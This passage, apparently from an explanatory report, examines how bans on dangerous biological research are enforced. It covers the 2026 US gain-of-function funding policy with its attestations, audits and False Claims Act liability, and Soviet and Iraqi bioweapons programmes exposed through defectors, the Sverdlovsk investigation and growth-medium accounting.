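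The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading American companies already meet such standards. That should make compliance cheaper, but it also means the law would mainly change how the remaining companies behave. The law's benefit depends on whether auditors can find those companies and test their screening as well as read their policies.

DNA screening has the same weakness as the select agent list, because the software flags dangerous orders by comparing them with what scientists already know. It also does not cover organisms that a laboratory gets from another source. The Las Vegas samples carried personal information linked to local medical facilities, which suggests that at least some came from patients. Mandatory screening would probably not have revealed either of Zhu's sites.

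The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops broader oversight. The bill also calls for an assessment of existing federal powers over biosafety and biosecurity. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome this because they think the country lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. The government could require every private laboratory that grows human pathogens to notify an authority, whether or not the organisms are select agents. Operating in secret would then be an offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a vial held a listed agent. The rule would create paperwork for many harmless laboratories, and a register would still not locate those that ignored it.

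The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists no later step. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

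## The United States ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Only a small part of it raises serious safety concerns, such as experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily among people. The United States has no general law against such experiments. Researchers need approval from the Select Agent Program for a few kinds of experiment on listed pathogens, but otherwise the government has limited them mainly by deciding which research to fund.

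### From a pause to a ban

The dispute began in late 2011 over two studies that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some scientists valued the studies for identifying mutations that could make the virus more dangerous in nature.

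In September 2014, the government told scientists at federally funded institutions to notify their institution if a project raised concerns about misuse. Institutions had to assess the project and report it if they shared the concern, or risk losing federal money. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects involving 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and found a handful that needed special attention, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

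The next month, the government paused funding for research expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, had to decide which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016 an NIH committee let through a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology based on assumptions, without deeper checks. The source is an advocacy group and the emails concern one decision, but they illustrate how much a funding ban depends on the people who classify the proposals.

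In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects, according to GAO. Three became acceptable for funding after scientists changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no money. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the 15 agents covered by the separate rules on misuse. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the department's review covered only enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Either very little such work was going on, or the people applying the definition missed some of it.

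A May 2024 White House policy would have sent more studies to special review (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025).

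On 5 May 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The replacement policy came more than ten months late.

NIH terminated support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspended the rest, and refused to consider exceptions. The University of Michigan's *Terminating gain-of-function research* (2025) gave researchers a week from the NIH notice to report work that might meet the criteria, so the suspension relied partly on scientists to identify their own projects. The health department does not regularly publish how many projects its agencies support or turn down because of risk. GAO recommended that it publish more information, and the department neither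 agreed nor disagreed.

### The seven forbidden outcomes

The White House released the present policy on 28 July 2026, eight days after its official date, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
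- disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resistant to drugs or other measures against it, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause significant harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. The US Government separately defines "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes but may not carry a substantial risk of doing so. Agencies can fund this work after an outside review, so many disputes will be about whether a risk is "substantial".

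### From attestation to penalty

Before applying for federal life-sciences funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. A "no" is called a negative attestation. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate, and the institution attests that the scientist classified the project correctly. The institution therefore shares responsibility for a false answer.

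If the project may meet either definition, the scientist and a local committee of at least five members write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a fuller analysis and a plan to change the experiment to keep it within the rules. A single national review body examines these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The policy describes it as an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies establish it and government officials sit on it. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, so it should at least be independent of the applicants.

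The agencies also check the negative attestations for proposals they are considering and pass them to the review body, which may randomly audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year.

Scientists must keep assessing their work after they receive funding. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. This rule covers unexpected results such as the lethal mousepox virus, which nobody could have predicted in an attestation. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The employer can face the same penalties, because an agency may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own. This gives universities a reason to check the forms before signing them.

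Penalising scientists for failing to recognise a result may also discourage them from reporting it late. A scientist who realises in June that an experiment should have stopped in March could lose their funding by saying so. Agencies could reduce this problem by promising lighter penalties to people who come forward before an audit. Agencies may also hesitate to cut off a large university for five years, because that would end hundreds of unrelated projects. If universities expect agencies to hesitate, the threat will deter them less than its severity suggests.

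### The chance of discovering a false attestation

Suppose a scientist signs the same false attestation every year and the review body audits the full 25%. The chance of at least one audit in three years is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. If an audit finds only half of violations, the chance of discovery is 12.5% a year and about 49% over five years. Even 12.5% would be enough to deter someone who stands to lose ten times what the experiment is worth, provided discovery always led to the penalty.

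The true chance of discovery is probably lower, because 25% is the maximum audit rate and the policy allows the review body to audit nothing. At a 5% audit rate, the chance of discovery over five years would fall to 12%. The policy also requires the written attestation when scientists apply for money, rather than every year. If a five-year project involves one attestation that is considered for audit once, the chance of discovery for the whole project is 12.5% even at the maximum rate.

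The workload will make the maximum audit rate hard to reach. If scientists submitted 10,000 negative attestations a year, the review body would have to do 2,500 audits, or about ten every working day, while also reviewing the riskiest proposals. A guaranteed minimum rate would help more than a high maximum, for the same reason that a fixed schedule solves the inspection game.

The policy does not specify whether auditors would visit laboratories or only read documents. Rereading the proposal could catch a scientist who described a forbidden experiment and misclassified it, but not one who left the experiment out.

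Outsiders may have a better chance of noticing an omission. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions it funds for certain genetic research to post their biosafety committees' minutes online, according to GAO. A campaign group could compare the minutes with scientists' papers, much as the Sunshine Project compared Texas A&M's safety records with what the university had told the government. A published paper may also reveal a banned experiment, but only after the experiment is over.

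### Liability under the False Claims Act

A false attestation could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an official who signs an attestation without checking anything may also be liable.

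The falsehood must also be "material", meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. Defendants often argue that the rule they broke was a technicality. The US Government therefore requires every life-sciences award to include a term confirming the recipient's agreement that compliance with the policy is material to payment. Courts treat such a term as evidence of materiality, but not conclusive proof.

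Suppose a scientist knows that a project is forbidden, signs a negative attestation and receives a grant of $1 million. If a court counted the whole grant as the government's loss, the damages would be $3 million. The Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, and a successful one usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which here would be $450,000 to $900,000.

This reward may do more for detection than the audits. About 60 outsiders knew of or suspected He Jiankui's experiment, and none is known to have alerted a Chinese authority. A technician in an American laboratory would have a financial reason to report a violation, and a lawyer working for a share of the reward would know where to take the evidence.

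However, the Act does not punish honest mistakes. An experiment falls outside the policy if experts would consider the dangerous outcome possible but highly unlikely, so an accused scientist can claim to have believed it was highly unlikely. A vaguer definition makes it harder to prove that the scientist was lying.

### Privately funded research and the bills in Congress

The ban covers only federal support, so a university with federal life-sciences funding may still do a dangerous gain-of-function experiment with a donor's money if no other law prevents it. The university must include the work in its annual report to its main federal funder, but the experiment may be over before the funder learns of it. The funder will treat the report as proprietary business information where appropriate, which may keep it from the public.

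The same gap existed in 2022, when Boston University officials said the federal rules did not cover a disputed study there because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Under the 2026 policy, the university might have to report a similar study but could still go ahead with it. Karmella Haynes, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, said that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but that how to enforce one was "beyond our charge", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

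According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute. An interagency group will consider possible laws and regulations, including ones covering privately funded research (Jones Day, 2026). Three bills introduced in 2025 would close little of the gap between the policy and a ban on all such research.

The Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. This is stricter than the policy, because a university would lose its grants even if it paid for the experiment with other money. But the Act would not restrain a company that receives no federal grants.

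The other two bills are the Senate and House versions of the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board to approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research. Senator Rand Paul reported the Senate version without amendment on 17 September 2025, according to the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). The president would appoint the board's eight members and the Senate would confirm them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece supporting the bill. The board would probably be more independent of the funding agencies than the present review body, but its power would still be limited to decisions about federal funding.

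A law covering private laboratories would also need an authority that knows where they are. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including those from privately funded research. The government had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

### Research done only on computers

A federally funded scientist may use software to design a new and dangerous biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

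The boundary between designing an organism and making one is practical to enforce. To make an organism, a scientist needs a laboratory, materials and perhaps synthetic DNA from a company that screens its orders, while a design on a laptop leaves inspectors very little to find. But a design could itself be dangerous, because if the scientist publishes it, others can try to make the agent with private money or in another country.

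*White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. How urgently a stricter rule is needed depends on what AI can do. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports fears that AI will make biological weapons easier to develop but suggests that it may not be very good at designing dangerous viruses in the short term.

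### Mirror organisms

A footnote to the first forbidden outcome adds "creation of mirror organisms". Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

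The first outcome concerns making an agent more harmful. Without the footnote, a scientist could argue that it does not cover an entirely new organism, because creating one does not enhance anything.

Banning something is easier before anyone can do it. No laboratory has to close and no company loses a product, so few people have a reason to oppose the rule. Detection should also be simpler than for ordinary pathogens, because a mirror organism could only have come from a laboratory, whereas a dangerous influenza virus in a freezer may have come from a patient.

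The start of the forbidden work is harder to identify, because the policy does not define a mirror organism and scientists could disagree about whether research on its components carries a "substantial risk" of creating one. If reviewers objected only to the final step, federal money could pay for most of the knowledge needed to take it, and a private laboratory could then finish the work. Until scientists are able to break the rule, their compliance will provide no useful evidence that it deters them, as was true of the 14-day limit on embryo research before 2016.

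### Too permissive or too restrictive

Supporters of the ban think the benefits of this research are too small to justify any risk of starting a pandemic. Wain-Hobson argues that nobody properly weighed the risks of the bird flu studies against their benefits beforehand, and that such work could not predict the next pandemic, which involved a coronavirus. This is a good objection to experiments meant to forecast natural outbreaks, but it is weaker against experiments that test whether a virus could become resistant to a drug, since their value does not depend on predicting which virus will spread next.

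Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

Seven of the eight also agreed that it can pose safety and security risks. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, although some raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. One expert considered that proven "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations. The lack of confirmed accidents is only modestly reassuring, because a single accident could start a pandemic.

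Critics fear that the ban will stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap is that the older rules on misuse covered 15 listed agents, while the new policy could apply to any agent that meets its definition. The policy also leaves room for essential medical products and allows faster reviews during emergencies, although researchers may not know in advance whether a project will qualify.

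Lipsitch said that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. For example, a team might want to know whether an influenza virus could develop resistance to a new drug. A strict reviewer could decide that the experiment has a substantial risk of producing a resistant virus and forbid it. A lenient one could decide that resistance is unlikely, or that a resistant strain would do little harm, and allow the experiment without outside review.

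Uncertainty about which experiments are banned may deter careful scientists more than careless ones. A careful scientist may drop a borderline project rather than face a long analysis, a 90-day review and a possible five-year exclusion. A less careful colleague can sign a negative attestation for the same experiment and avoid the review. Frequent audits would make signing riskier, and published examples of permitted and forbidden experiments would help the careful scientist decide.

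### Guidance and enforcement by November 2026

One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. No agency appears to have published its guidance by mid-November, and Jones Day's 17 November summary of the policy mentions none. The agencies also had to establish the national review body by 18 October.

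NIH is keeping its pause on all the work it has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until the guidance and the review body are in place. The policy keeps the government-wide suspension of such research in force until then, so any delay also holds up projects that the review body might approve.

The government has had little chance to use the new penalties, because agencies have until January 2027 to write them into awards. So far it has enforced the ban mainly through the terminations and suspensions that began in 2025. These stopped projects that officials or universities had already identified, which is much easier than finding a scientist who has signed a false attestation.

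## Secret biological weapons research in the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran secret biological weapons programmes, so the governments that should have enforced the ban were breaking it. Only outsiders could expose the programmes, usually with help from defectors. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty that gave nobody the right to inspect its laboratories. Iraq, after losing the 1991 Gulf War, had to accept the most intrusive weapons inspections attempted until then.

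### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and lacks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans any biological agent or toxin that has no peaceful justification, and has no list of forbidden organisms. It also bans the means of delivering such agents or toxins in war. As Lentzos explains in *Biology's Misuse Potential* (2016), the convention complements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

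Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had made when the treaty opened for signature in 1972. But the same flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Assessing compliance therefore often means judging intent, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 2002 analysis in Issues in Science and Technology.

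A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council, so it could veto any investigation of itself. The only formal complaint so far came in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation.

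Members have also agreed to exchange information each year about their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. These "confidence-building measures" are not legally binding, and nobody checks the declarations. According to Issues in Science and Technology, only 70 of the 139 members sent in any declaration from 1987 to 1995, and only 11 took part every year.

### The Soviet programme

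Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. In the early 1970s, as the government was joining the treaty, it expanded the work and set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made ordinary medical products. The armed forces and the health and agriculture ministries ran other parts of the programme. Estimates that rely heavily on defectors suggest that about 60,000 people worked in the programme at its peak in the late 1980s, roughly half of them for Biopreparat. The programme continued for 17 years after the treaty took effect, until President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in April 1992.

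The Soviet Union pursued biological weapons partly because many of its officials wrongly assumed that the United States had hidden its own programme, rather than ended it, after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that they were derelict or had changed to other work. Inspections might therefore have weakened the case for the Soviet programme as well as exposing it.

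Western governments suspected the Soviet programme almost from the start. In 1975 American newspapers described satellite photographs of possible weapons plants, but a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant from above. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. UN investigators could not reach a conclusion because the accused countries refused them access to the sites, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Independent scientists found that the "yellow rain" villagers in South-East Asia had described was largely pollen in bee droppings, and the weakness of the US accusation made it easier to dismiss accusations with better evidence.

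In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally told Congress that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration was right, but much of its evidence was secret, and other governments had little reason to trust the word of the Soviet Union's rival.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. After the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was plausible because livestock in the region did catch anthrax. American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but could not go there to check.

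Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, at first thought the Soviet explanation could be true. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to test that explanation. The KGB had removed hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that officials had compiled for compensation.

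The researchers worked out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow band running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died of anthrax in villages along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, because shoppers would have carried it home in every direction.

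Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria rather than eaten them. In 1994, 15 years after the accident, Meselson's team published its conclusion in *Science* that the spores had escaped into the air from the military laboratory.

Even this did not prove that the laboratory had broken the treaty. The team estimated that the accident could have released less than a gram of spores, and the treaty allows countries to keep small amounts of anthrax to test vaccines. The strongest evidence that the Soviet Union was developing weapons came from people who had worked on them.

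### Pasechnik's defection and the visits that followed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to Paris. He described a programme much larger than British and American analysts had imagined, and he could explain which institutes took part and how their civilian cover worked. The analysts could then reinterpret photographs and reports they already had.

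A scientist this senior came forward only 14 years after the treaty entered into force. If each of 60,000 staff had had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of informing a foreign government, the West could have expected six informants a year. The true chance must have been far lower. Many staff did not know the purpose of their work, few could travel abroad, and the KGB watched those who did. The outsiders who knew about He Jiankui's experiment were much freer to speak.

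Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information from the public and raised it privately with Soviet leaders in May 1990, when they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. In January 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw equipment and capacity that the official explanations did not justify, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Alibek, who had helped to prepare the sites for the visit, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme's purpose was offensive.

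Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with military sites to follow. Western experts visited several more former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments could not agree on rules for the military laboratories, and the visits lapsed.

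The visits helped confirm what Pasechnik had reported and put pressure on the leadership to close the programme. They did not establish what happened at the main Russian military laboratories, which no Western inspector has entered. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The result was more complete in Kazakhstan, which inherited a large Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. The new government did not want to keep the plant, and the United States paid for its demolition.

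### Counting growth medium in Iraq

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991. In April 1991 the Security Council had already imposed a much stricter obligation, requiring Iraq to declare and give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) could inspect any site it chose, interview staff, copy documents and install cameras.

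In August 1991 Iraq told the first biological inspectors that it had done only a small amount of defensive research. Inspectors also visited Al Hakam, an isolated desert site that Iraq said produced animal feed. They had doubts, but the equipment was consistent with that explanation. Al Hakam later turned out to be Iraq's main biological weapons production plant, so the right to enter the site had not been enough on its own to expose it.

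The best evidence of Iraq's programme came from trade records. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons programme needs far more. UNSCOM obtained sales information from exporting countries' governments and compared Iraq's purchases with what its hospitals could have used.

In 1988 alone, Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply, although the medium usually lasts only a few years. Much of it also came in containers far larger than hospitals normally buy. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Seven years of hospital use would have explained only 1.4 tonnes. Iraq said that it had sent the rest to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991, but it could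 not provide convincing records.

On 10 April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used some of the medium to produce biological weapons. Iraq was hoping sanctions would end, but that was now unlikely unless it gave a better explanation.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | UNSCOM reports the missing growth medium to the Security Council |
| 1 July | Iraq admits producing anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons but denies filling any weapons |
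| 8 August | Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, flees to Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq admits filling bombs and missile warheads |
| 20 August | Iraq hands over more than half a million pages of weapons documents |

Kamel was also Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Iraq had admitted to production more than five weeks before he defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing the programme. That admission was mostly the result of material accounting. His defection mattered because the government feared what he would tell the inspectors and tried to disclose it first. It then admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. The documents came from a chicken farm he owned.

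It took UNSCOM more than four years to get Iraq's first admission, despite powers that few governments would accept in peacetime. Conditions also favoured the method, because Iraq bought its growth medium abroad, the sellers kept records, and the quantity far exceeded civilian need. A country with a large pharmaceutical industry could make its own growth medium or have a legitimate use for tonnes of it. Scientific progress has probably weakened the method further, since Lentzos reports that production now needs less space and smaller equipment.

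### The claims of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors demolished Al Hakam in 1996, but they could not verify Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. Iraq had kept too few records to prove it. UNSCOM therefore still listed agents and growth medium as unaccounted for when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Many people outside government agreed. In 2002 *Issues in Science and Technology* included Iraq among about 12 countries that experts believed to have active programmes. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents.

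Powell's claim about the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom intelligence officers called "Curveball". American intelligence officers had not questioned him about it. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and days after Powell's speech they searched the site where the engineer claimed to have worked but found nothing to support his story. By March 2003 they had carried out 731 inspections across the country without finding evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month. In 2011 the engineer admitted he had made up the story about the laboratories.

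After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,000 people led by the United States, searched for the weapons with full access to sites, documents and prisoners. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological stocks in 1991 and 1992. It found no direct evidence of biological weapons work for military purposes after 1996. It concluded that two trailers that officials had presented as mobile weapons laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

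In 1995 the missing material was good evidence of a weapons programme, because Iraq had no innocent explanation for buying 39 tonnes of growth medium. By 2003 everyone knew that Iraq had once had a programme, and gaps in its records were poor evidence that anything remained, because there would have been similar gaps whether Iraq had hidden the weapons or destroyed them in secret. Analysts also interpreted Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, but the Iraq Survey Group suggested that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

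Intelligence agencies were also selective about which defectors they believed. In August 1995 Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons. This was broadly correct but received much less attention than his revelations about the programme's past. A defector can be an excellent source on places and events that inspectors can check, as Pasechnik was, but a terrible one if nobody can question him or test his claims.

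Biological weapons were only one part of the case for a war that killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, so we cannot attribute all of those deaths to this error. But the war shows how much harm a false alarm between states can do. It may also have weakened deterrence, because Iraq's government was overthrown after it had given up the weapons. Another government might conclude that compliance would not protect it.

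False suspicions about states are common. In a 2017 study, Seth Carus examined the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. According to the summary of his results in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one and 18 probably never had one. Suspicion was therefore wrong in at least 41% of cases. This error rate is much lower than in the screening example, where more than 90% of the researchers flagged were innocent, but it is still far too high to justify punishing a country on suspicion alone. We also cannot learn from the study how many programmes nobody suspected.

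A good investigation can show that an accusation is false. In 1992 the UN secretary-general sent experts to check claims that rebels in Mozambique and Armenian forces in Azerbaijan had used chemical weapons. Issues in Science and Technology reports that they found both claims false. The secretary-general can still order such investigations, but only into the alleged use of weapons, and countries have no legal duty to let the experts in.

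### The collapse of the verification protocol in 2001

Treaty members began considering a system of inspections while the revelations from Russia and Iraq were still fresh. Government experts concluded in 1993 that declarations combined with visits could increase confidence and deter violations. Negotiations on a protocol, an additional agreement that would have bound those who joined it, began in 1997. In April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. According to Issues in Science and Technology, it had four main elements:

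- compulsory declarations of the biodefence and biotechnology sites that a country could most easily turn to weapons work
- consultations to resolve questions about those declarations, with visits if necessary
- visits to declared sites chosen at random
- short-notice investigations of any suspected site, declared or not, and of alleged attacks

Most delegations were willing to negotiate on this basis, but the new George W. Bush administration found 37 serious problems with it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch violators and would create a false sense of security. They also thought it would burden drug and biotechnology companies and could expose American biodefence secrets. On 25 July 2001 the United States withdrew from the talks. Other countries briefly considered continuing without it, then gave up.

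The Soviet and Iraqi programmes give some support to the American argument. UNSCOM had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, but its inspectors visited Al Hakam and still could not prove what it was for. Visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 had the same difficulty, even though Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist writing in Paxton's collection, argues that inspection is difficult in general because military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart and closely integrated, so an inspector strict enough to catch cheating will also see many legitimate secrets.

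Other delegations replied that the text was flawed but reasonably balanced intrusive inspections against protecting secrets. Inspections can also be useful without catching a violator in the act. In Iraq, UNSCOM checked each false declaration against trade records and interviews, and the government eventually ran out of believable explanations. The Soviet Union never had to make a detailed declaration that outsiders could test. A protocol would also have made refusing entry a violation in itself, so other countries would not have needed to prove what was inside the building.

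The argument that inspections create false security is weaker. Members who know that inspections miss many violations can treat a clean report as modest evidence and keep gathering intelligence. The objection would be good only if governments became complacent, which the United States was unlikely to do. The concern about secrets was real, but it looked less respectable after September 2001, when the *New York Times* revealed American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its annual declarations. Some arms control experts thought at least one of these projects came close to breaking the treaty.

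At a conference in November 2001, John Bolton, who led the American delegation, accused Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan of having biological weapons programmes. He called the protocol "dead" and proposed nine voluntary measures instead, such as national laws against possessing biological weapons. Such laws could help catch terrorists, but a government that runs a secret programme is unlikely to prosecute its own scientists. On the last day, the United States demanded a formal end to the negotiating group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year.

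### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the kind of inspections the protocol would have introduced. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, which can take place at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, whether the site is declared or not.

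The accused country cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive and can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. It may cover secret equipment or documents, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that they have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

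No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though some members distrust each other. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of repeated violations, including a nerve agent attack in England in 2018 and the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine.

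The inspection game offers one explanation. A government that demands a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence and may demand an inspection in return. A fruitless inspection therefore does the accuser serious harm, even if it does not harm the inspectors, so most governments prefer to raise their suspicions privately.

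Challenge inspections may still deter some violations even if none takes place, but only if potential violators believe that someone would request one. That belief becomes less likely with each decade that passes without a request. Choosing a few undeclared sites at random every year would make an inspection less of an accusation. The biological protocol would have used random selection only for sites that countries had declared.

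### Penalties for a state

To deter violations, detection also has to lead to a penalty, and the Soviet Union never faced one for its biological weapons. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's evidence private because they had more to gain from good relations with Moscow. In the earlier notation, S was close to zero, so even a high chance of detection might not have deterred Soviet leaders. Iraq faced severe sanctions, but only because it had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

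Some researchers therefore want to focus on what governments expect to gain and lose. In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that states have too much money and expertise for controls on materials to stop them. They propose making biological weapons less attractive through greater openness, better ways to trace attacks to their source, and more reliable penalties. In the same collection, Amanda Moodie Muldowney warns that exposing a violator also has drawbacks for the victim and other countries, which helps explain why governments hesitate to do it.

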